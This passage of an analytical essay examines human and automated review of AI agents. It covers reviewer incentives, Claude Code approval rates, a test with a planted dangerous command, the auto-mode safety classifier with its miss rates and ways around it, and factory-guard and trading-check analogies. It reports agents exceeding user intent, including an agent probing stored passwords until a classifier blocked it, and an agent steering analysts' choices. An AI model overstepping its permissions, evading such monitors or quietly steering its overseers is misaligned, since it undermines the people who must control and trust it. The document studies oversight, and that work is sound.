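For many firms, the easiest choice will be to drop review, and sometimes that will be the right choice. Sentinels keep the cost of attention steady, but each real error caught still gets more expensive as real errors become rarer. In the example, the firm pays about €526 in bonuses per real error caught when the agent errs once in 1,000 payments. If a wrong payment costs the firm €8,400, the bonuses are worth paying. Once errors are rarer than about 1 in 16,000 payments, it is cheaper to let the clerks go and absorb the losses. This calculation includes only the firm's own losses, so if a mistake mostly hurts a customer or a patient, the firm may stop checking long before it should.

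Firms can also give up careful review even when it would still create more value. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can do a job carefully or just adequately. It assumes that AI makes both easier but reduces the effort of adequate work more, which widens the gap in effort between them.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a firm. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker 2, while adequate work succeeds nine times in ten and costs her 1. Care raises her chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the firm has to pay her 10 for success to cover the extra cost of 1, which leaves a profit of 90. If AI cuts the two costs to 1.8 and 0.5, the extra cost of care rises to 1.3, the necessary pay rises to 13, and profit from careful work falls to 87. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the firm can instead pay her 0.5 for adequate work and make 89.5.

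The firm therefore switches to adequate work, although careful work would create a total value of 98.2, compared with 89.5 for adequate work. The worker loses a rent of 8, and the firm earns slightly less than it did before AI arrived. Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt the AI on their own even when both sides end up worse off. This result depends on AI helping more with adequate work than with careful work. An AI that mainly made checking easier would have the opposite effect.

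Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier, arguing in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that does so will improve outcomes. In the pay formula, halving the cost of effort halves the reward the firm must offer. But easier checking may not be more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

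### What happens when researchers pay people to check

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice where one's own judgment would have been better, and it can be a sensible way to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least her own minus λ/(γ + β). Here λ is the monetary value she puts on the effort of solving the problem herself, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If she values that effort at €0.50 and a right answer leaves her €10 better off than a wrong one, she accepts an AI up to five percentage points less accurate than she is, such as one that is right 92% of the time when she would be right 97% of the time.

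Researchers proposed a bonus for solving a problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer, and tested it on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. The maximum payment was £1.80 under every scheme. With a flat reward of 6p per correct answer, accuracy was 64.3%. When the researchers halved this and added a 3p bonus for every correct independent answer, accuracy fell to 63.2%, as people tried to earn the bonus even where the AI was better. A 6p bonus only for cases where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 65.3%, just one percentage point above the flat reward, and people classified fewer photographs.

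Larger effects appeared in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI. In the first, accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. The third offered half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted more than half of it. The design does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. An employer can rarely give immediate feedback on real work, because it does not yet know the right answer, but it could do so on sentinels.

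In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and answered correctly more often, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI. Changing what the AI shows people can also help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave fact-checkers different versions of an AI assistant. The fact-checkers relied too heavily on the assistant when it displayed its verdict and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence.

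Agarwal and colleagues found that people relied too little on AI. They paid participants 35 cents for each statement correctly judged true or false, plus a chance to win $20 that improved with accuracy. Showing participants the AI's assessment lowered three measures of effort, including time spent, by 9–11%, but the drop in effort did little harm to their judgment. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to follow it. They failed to do so mainly because they overrated their own information.

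That AI, GPT-4o, was wrong on 27% of statements. In the pay model, an error rate that high gives people plenty of reason to check, so the modest fall in effort does not contradict the theory. None of these experiments tested people on an AI that errs once in 1,000 tasks, where the theory predicts the most trouble. People's attention may also fail when errors are that rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, and that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount.

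One response is to have people check only some of the AI's output. Jain and colleagues sent reviewers the 280 of 1,918 statements on which their AI was least confident. Unaided people were right on 71.3% of these, and the AI on 60.5%. Splitting the work this way, with the evidence display, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. Paying for accuracy also becomes affordable again, because people check statements where errors are common. However, this approach misses the AI's confident mistakes, because people never review those statements.

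The share of work that people should do may keep shrinking. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to estimate the best division of work with a newer model. With GPT-4o, people should handle 45.5% of statements, which improves accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, they should handle 13.9%, for a gain of 0.4 points. A manager who saw only the 0.4-point gain could easily conclude that the reviewers were not worth their wages.

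### An employer who does not want review

Sentinels work only if the employer wants the errors found. The director sets both the share of planted errors and the bonus for catching them, and if either is zero, the clerks lose their extra reason to read. She may have kept the clerks only because a customer's contract requires a human to approve every payment. Approving payments without reading them satisfies that contract as well as careful review, and costs less.

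Such a firm has reasons to avoid sentinels. They cost €125 a day in the example, and the customer might ask to see the results, which show that the firm's clerks miss half of the planted errors. If the customer insisted on tests, the firm could plant errors too obvious to miss and report a perfect score.

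## How review becomes automatic approval, and what happens when software replaces the reviewer

Even a manager who wants errors caught has to contend with habit. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because the software can record every request for approval and every answer. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it makes most file changes or runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

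Approval rates that high could still reflect careful reading, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of that gap is unrelated to vigilance, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer approval requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. About 62% of users had tried the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive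 sessions started in bypass mode and so had no routine review.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it run without approving its actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

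That is plausible, but the likely reasons for the interruptions make it less reassuring. Anthropic had Claude infer them from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on agent autonomy from the start, in which case experience changed them less than it seems.

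### One dangerous command

Testing whether people read what they approve requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

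The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Readers can calculate how often the two agreed from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own.

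Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even testers early in a session let through about five dangerous commands in six.

The rarity of dangerous commands probably explains some of the rest. Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and volunteers who saw only a short description still refused 45% of the unsafe ones. Here, a tester might approve dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appeared.

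The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The experiment doesn't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic ran the study, and it sells the agent, which becomes more useful when people stop interrupting it. It reports that business customers who adopted automated checking produce about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. The 89% also depends on which commands were tested. Still, the gap would remain even if developers at work caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, since they would then catch 54%.

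### A model at the gate

In auto mode, this classifier, a second AI model, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of a person. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since developers can inspect and undo such edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A second stage then reasons through whatever the first one flagged.

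The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete some from the shared server. The classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The agent then has to look for a safer way to do the job or ask her.

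In March, auto mode was an experimental option that users had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised them to use it only in isolated environments, where a mistake could not affect anything important. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode. Large organisations still had to opt in.

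That exception did not last long. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a Chinese-language beginners' guide (timwei, 2026), says that every plan has started in auto mode since an update on 25 September. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan, for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor in recent versions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

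Other developers are also starting to hand approval to software. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a review mode in OpenAI's Codex in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval for actions at the edge of the main agent's permissions.

### Is the software a better reviewer?

For the quarter of sessions that began in bypass mode, almost any competent classifier is an improvement. Auto mode also suspends the very broad permissions that people had written to avoid approval requests, so the classifier now checks commands that used to run unread. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks altogether. Since mid-May, the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

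The classifier also does better than people who were still reviewing commands. The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions under the classifier for the same number to take effect. A 25% rise in finished code suggests a much smaller increase in attempts, even though longer unsupervised runs give an agent more chances to go wrong.

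A classifier doesn't get tired, and its makers can improve it for everyone at once, which is much easier than it would be to train a million users to read more carefully. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting staged attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

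False alarms, which would send people back to bypass mode, are rare. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff. If a similar classifier checked the payments firm's 500 daily payments with the same error rate, it would hold up two legitimate ones a day.

Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms. In its March tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Human reviewers also trade safety for convenience, but each makes that choice for her own work, whereas Anthropic made it for all its users.

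The set contained only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker support for the experiment than it appears, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

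All this is a good reason to replace reviewers who click without reading, but it doesn't show that the classifier does better than someone with the time, knowledge and motivation to read. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, the company still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Customers or staff already depend on these systems, so a missed error in such a change does the most harm.

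### Who controls the classifier

A catch rate measures how well a classifier performs under one set of instructions, and people can change some of those instructions. Anthropic writes the fixed part, which covers how to interpret an action and what counts as the user's consent. Customers can edit the rest, including which outside systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. An organisation can share permission rules with all its developers, but Anthropic's *Configure permissions* notes that each developer can also customise their own.

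If the payments firm used a classifier like this, the finance director could add "payments to existing suppliers" to the exceptions. The software would still catch 89% of the dangerous payments in a test, but it would let through a payment to a fraudster who had taken over an existing supplier's account.

Turning the classifier off is even easier, because a user can leave auto mode during a session by pressing two keys. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's private code to an outside site, but a user who wants to take one of these actions can change mode or run the command herself. Administrators can also choose between a human reviewer and a software one, by setting a default for the whole organisation or disabling auto mode.

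Sometimes a block by the classifier leaves the decision to the user. When timwei asked Claude to upload an article, the upload failed. Claude suspected that the computer was using the wrong account and tried to look through the computer's stored passwords, but the classifier blocked it. Claude then gave timwei two commands to run by hand, and the upload worked. The block put a person in charge of a sensitive step, as it should. But it was past midnight, and running two commands supplied by the agent is not very different from clicking "approve".

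The largest change was Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default. Vonk had chosen auto mode himself and accepted the risk. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. These users can return to manual approval, but many won't know there was a decision to make. They still bear the consequences of whatever the classifier misses, although fewer of them are now watching.

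### Being ready to step in

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible safeguard, but it is subject to Bainbridge's irony of automation. The user may not have looked at the session for an hour, and she now has to make a judgment just when the agent keeps trying things it shouldn't. To decide well, she has to work out what the agent has done, what it is attempting and why the classifier blocked it. Mitchell and colleagues call this understanding "situation awareness", which people lose when they go from doing a task to watching it.

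They also describe two biases that make recovery harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. Both can affect a user who returns to a stalled session and reads the agent's confident account of the problem.

Their broader thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires. They make this argument in a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Some of that research directly concerns agents, such as the finding that experienced developers tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code which passed its tests was correct. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that found reduced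 brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The tester experiment measured attention over a single session, so it cannot show whether skill fades over years.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train models using approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers who approve anything fluent will teach the models to write fluent, easily skimmed summaries. Those summaries would make careful review even less likely. The mechanism is credible, but they present it as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed.

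A common objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support because they appear to be learning a different way to supervise. Among Anthropic's own staff, though, interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, because they were paying less attention, or both.

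Even people who have kept their skills can run out of time to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly see the work through another layer of software.

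Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Engineers learn to judge code partly by having colleagues correct their mistakes. A company that trains fewer beginners now may have fewer people able to overrule an agent in ten years, though Anthropic's hiring figures are too recent to test this.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to preserve reviewers' skills, such as regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and breaks or retraining for those who miss planted errors. These measures take time away from production, and the damage they prevent may not appear for years, so a manager under pressure to save money will find them easy to postpone. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend tracking whether reviewers speed up while their approval rate stays the same, but warn that an employer could turn this monitoring into surveillance.

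### Decisions people still contest

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that human attention is better spent on reviewing plans than individual requests. If an agent's task involves 50 requests and the user glances at each for ten seconds, she spends over eight minutes on review and probably catches very little. In the same time she could read one plan properly. She can also judge a plan better, because it concerns what she wants done, while a shell command may be full of technical details she doesn't understand.

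However, larger decisions don't guarantee independent judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts about an hour with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts made four choices about method, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per unit of cost, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip secretly determined which one Claude Code would favour, and it made the best honest case for that option.

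On the four choices of method, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when explaining their decisions, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The final recommendation seemed harder to sway. The agent's preference there shifted it by only 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. So a person can resist pressure on the large decision and still have it settled by smaller ones she barely considered. Something similar could happen to a user who studies a plan closely but accepts the assumptions the agent built it on.

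The trial does not show that the analysts decided badly, because neither option was wrong and deferring to a well-argued case can be reasonable. The trial was also small, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the effect on the choices of method is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the result as a challenge for human oversight, a conclusion unlikely to help sell agents.

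Mitchell and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This probably helps, but the trial suggests it has limits. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the share who switched by 53 percentage points. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, would instruct the agent to point out each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That at least shows reviewers the smaller decisions, although the agent still supplies the arguments on both sides.

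Plan review can disappear for the same reason as command review. Reading a plan takes minutes, and if the last thirty plans were fine, reading the next one starts to seem like a formality. Vonk stopped using Claude Code's plan mode in June and moved all his work to auto mode. A firm that wants to keep plan review has to reserve it for decisions that people have some reason to dispute.

In the payments firm, software could check the 500 routine payments while the clerks decided whether to accept new suppliers or change the bank details of existing ones. Ten such decisions a day, at ten minutes each, would take 100 minutes. Ten minutes is enough time for a clerk to phone the supplier, on a number the firm already had, before she looks at the agent's recommendation. The call gives her evidence that did not come from the agent.

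## Removing the reasons for bypass: factory guards and trading checks

Even the payments firm's most useful check gives somebody a reason to skip it, because a colleague may be waiting for the goods while a clerk spends ten minutes phoning the supplier. Factories and stockbrokers had this problem long before AI agents. Safety experts tried to redesign factory safeguards so that nobody would gain by disabling them, and a US regulator made every stockbroker carry out the same checks so that none could win business by skipping them.

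### Guards that slow the work

Many industrial machines have guards, such as a door that stops a lathe when someone opens it. A worker who wants a better view of the cutting tool, or who has to clear a jam quickly, may disable the guard, which safety engineers call "defeating" it. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports an investigation of how common this was, carried out for the HVBG, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers.

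For *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from insurers' inspectors and companies' safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of guards were out of action, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The companies' specialists gave a somewhat lower estimate of just under a third. When asked for the reasons, respondents most often mentioned time, with faster work, pressure to perform and higher output making up 43% of their answers.

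The researchers also had inspectors examine 202 machines with defeated guards, together with the operators where possible. Most of the machines were fairly new, and about half had the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety requirements. Where workers had defeated a guard to run the machine automatically or set it up, 30–40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, the engineer Tomei (2012) recalls at least two machines made unusable by their protective devices.

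In 69% of cases where workers had disabled a guard for a particular task, they left it disabled when the machine went back to automatic running. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues explain the gap by experience, since someone who has got away with it a thousand times concludes that nothing ever happens. Clerks who have approved thousands of correct payments can make the same mistake, although they don't risk injury as the operators did.

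Employers often knew about the practice, and in nearly 60% of the cases they tolerated it. In 14%, operators were expected to take part, but much of this pressure came from coworkers, and Apfeld and colleagues conclude that the firm actively expected it in only about 7%. These figures come only from firms where inspectors had found a defeated guard, so they overstate how common tolerance is. In the general survey, respondents thought that about a third of all firms tolerated the practice.

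The HVBG's successor, the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents from all sectors. Respondents estimated that guards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines overall and 39.6% in wood and metal processing, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The earlier survey covered only metalworking and asked about guards instead of machines, so the results are not directly comparable. But they show little sign of improvement in metalworking, even though 57% of respondents believed the practice had declined over the previous ten years.

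Just over half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware that a guard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, 33% of machines had defeated guards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was about twice as high (36.8% against 17.9%). Some of this difference may arise because firms with badly designed machines have more accidents and more reason to tolerate defeated guards.

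The total harm is uncertain because the insurers' accident statistics did not record whether someone had defeated a guard. Experts attribute just over a quarter of machine accidents to defeated guards, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year.

### Making the guarded way the easier way

If people defeat guards because guards slow them down, a guard that slows them down less should need less enforcement. The follow-up survey offers some support. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which can stop a machine when someone reaches in. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance, though they may also be harder to disable.

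The insurers' research institute turned the idea into an assessment matrix for the incentive to bypass a protective device. DGUV offers the matrix to designers, who can use it with ISO 14119, the international standard for devices that stop a machine when its guard opens. The designer lists every task people do on the machine, including cleaning and repair. For each task, she asks whether it is possible with the guard in place and whether it would be faster or easier without it. If it would be, she changes the design and asks again. For example, she might add a window so the operator can see what he needs to, or a special mode that lets the machine move slowly while the door is open.

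A designer who thought only about normal production would miss most of the reasons workers bypass guards. In the follow-up survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which workers most often defeat guards, and just over half named setting up and repair.

The payments firm could assess its review gate in the same way.

| Task | Why it is easier without review | Possible redesign |
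|---|---|---|
| Paying a routine invoice | The clerk has to search three programs for the order | Show the invoice, order and account number side by side |
| Correcting a rejected payment | The corrected version goes to the back of the queue | Return it to the same clerk with the change highlighted |
| Paying an urgent invoice | It waits behind 200 that are not urgent | Sort the queue by due date |
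| Testing a new version of the agent | Every trial payment needs a real approval | Provide a test mode with no connection to the bank |
| Paying while a clerk is on holiday | The queue takes twice as long | Train a deputy in another department |

Apfeld and colleagues add that a machine should not run any faster with its guard disabled. The firm could do something similar by sending all payments to the bank in one batch at five o'clock. A payment that skipped review at noon would then reach the supplier no sooner than one approved at three. An impatient buyer would have no reason to ask for an exemption, although the finance director still would, because skipping review saves wages.

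Apfeld and colleagues also recommend that firms involve operators when ordering a machine. More than half of the firms in their detailed survey had not done so. For the payments firm, this would mean letting the clerks try a review screen before the firm buys it.

Neither German survey tested whether the method lowers the rate of defeated guards. Since 2006, rules and standards have increasingly required manufacturers and operators to remove incentives to defeat guards, yet the estimated rate in wood and metal processing was still close to 40%. Some of those machines may be older than the rules, and the survey did not record which machines' designers had used the method. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly the reasons people give for defeating guards and the difference between doors and light barriers. The method plausibly works, but a firm that copied it for its AI agents would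 be trying something unproven.

### Trading without checks

Some checks take time however well engineers design them, and in stock trading a tiny delay can be expensive. Only an exchange's members can send it orders directly, so other traders need a broker. In the 2000s, many brokers let clients' trading programs send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. If nobody checked these orders first, this was called "unfiltered" or "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know what its clients were doing.

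The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38% of US stock trading, up from 9% in 2005 (Spicer, *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*). Access with checks had grown only slightly. The estimate is rough, and one broker gave a range of 10–38%.

Speed was a large part of the attraction. *Land of Sponsored Access*, by Aite's Lee, gives typical delays of 250–350 microseconds for an unfiltered order and 550–750 for a filtered one. The checks took only about 125 microseconds, or one eight-thousandth of a second, but many of these clients used programs that raced to react to each price change, and a program whose order arrives second may get nothing. Filtered access also tended to cost clients more, so a broker that dropped its checks could offer a faster service at a lower price.

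A careful broker therefore risked losing customers to a careless one. Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered naked access, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs did not. The careful brokers had an obvious commercial interest in a rule that applied to all brokers, and Goldman Sachs publicly supported one.

### The same delay for everyone

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted unanimously in November 2010 to end naked access. Its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must be designed to stop orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes.

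The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which adopted the rule, gives an example of why checking afterwards is too late. A faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had accepted clients' assurances that they had suitable controls, even though the clients had the most to gain from switching them off. The rule lets a broker hand over specific checks only to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out. Each broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

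The rule covers brokers' trading for themselves as well as for clients. Some firms objected that only naked access was dangerous enough to justify the rule. Wedbush had offered naked access, but it wanted certain checks on all orders because this would eliminate the "performance or speed differential" and so encourage firms to use the checks. Brokers can't attract clients by skipping a check that every order has to pass.

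The SEC accepted that the rule might slow trading and make it harder to find a buyer or seller. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the checks added delay and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market, but that trading became easier and cheaper. Firms that continuously offer to buy and sell shares lose money when a faster program trades at an old price before they can update it. The rule gave them more time to do so, and competition led them to pass the benefit on to other traders.

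So the common delay mostly hurt those whose profits depended on being faster than others. This suggests that a shared safety rule need not make a whole industry worse off. But the finding concerns trading costs and does not show how many faulty orders the checks stopped.

### Knight Capital

The rule was fully in force by the end of November 2011, but it did not prevent a major failure at Knight Capital, a large broker, eight months later. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order router, the software that sends orders to exchanges, malfunctioned after an incorrect update. According to the SEC (2013), it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that this pushed the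 firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

Knight had controls, but they did not cover this failure. It had no adequate check just before orders left for the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison should have revealed millions of orders where far fewer were expected. Knight had also set a limit on its total exposure, but had not connected the account that received these trades to the automatic controls that monitored that exposure.

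Staff also had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so a larger one would probably have given it little more reason to be careful. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It should also have considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm seems to have underestimated a rare danger, much as machine operators do.

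The Market Access Rule removed the competitive reason to have no checks, but it could not ensure that each broker built good ones. It requires "reasonably designed" controls and leaves the details to the broker, because a firm serving small investors faces different risks from one serving high-speed traders. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, criticise the resulting patchwork of guidance and count about $80 million in fines over the rule's first decade.

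### Which remedy suits which check

Redesign suits checks that are more trouble than they need to be. A firm can do it without waiting for a regulator, and workers have little reason to resist a guard that doesn't get in their way. But someone in charge has to want the check to work, and an easier version has to be possible. The payments firm can save its clerks from searching three programs, but a careful phone call will still take time.

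An industry-wide rule suits a check that burdens firms even when it is well designed. If every firm had to wait a day before paying into a supplier's new bank account, no supplier could complain that a competing firm paid faster, and the clerk would have time to phone the supplier to confirm the account. However, such a rule can make cheating more profitable, because a firm that secretly skips the check gains most when all its competitors are slow. The regulator therefore has to inspect firms as well as write the rule.

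Imposing the same delay on everyone also requires a point where the rule can be enforced. The SEC could reach every order on a US exchange through the exchange's members, who are all registered brokers. Companies that use AI agents don't have to go through a comparable gatekeeper, so it is harder to impose a common delay on them, even if an AI law requires one.

The two remedies work best together. The SEC could demand checks on every order because software could do them in microseconds. It estimated that setting up the technology would cost an average broker $51,000, although Wedbush put the cost of building suitable systems at over $2 million a year. If the rule had required a person to approve each order, it would have ended high-speed trading, and the industry would have fought it much harder. It would help to make reviewing AI agents faster and less expensive before asking a whole industry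 to do it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A machine guard has the narrow purpose of keeping people away from moving parts. Anyone can test it by opening the door and seeing whether the machine stops. An engineer can similarly test a trading limit by sending an oversized order in a test system and seeing whether the software rejects it. Knight's losses show that firms may not run the right tests, even though such tests were possible.

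An engineer who replaces a guard door with a light barrier can check within a minute whether it still protects workers. If a firm shortens a clerk's review of an agent's payments to make it less tiresome, it can't easily tell whether it has removed an annoyance or some of the protection, because she is supposed to notice anything wrong, including kinds of fraud that nobody at the firm has thought of. Planted errors can show whether she catches familiar problems, but not whether she would recognise a new one.

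This also limits how unobtrusive review can be. A light barrier can be unobtrusive because engineers can specify the danger exactly, as a hand in the wrong place. With an AI agent, working out whether an action is dangerous is most of the reviewer's job. The classifier in Claude Code is an attempt at something like a light barrier for agents, but it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

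Some parts of the job are still narrow enough for automatic checks that work like a factory guard. Software can hold any payment that exceeds a limit, duplicates an earlier one or goes to a changed account number, and the firm can test each check every morning with a dummy payment. The checks take almost no time, so nobody gains much by avoiding them. A dummy payment can't show whether a new supplier is genuine, so the clerk still has to phone.

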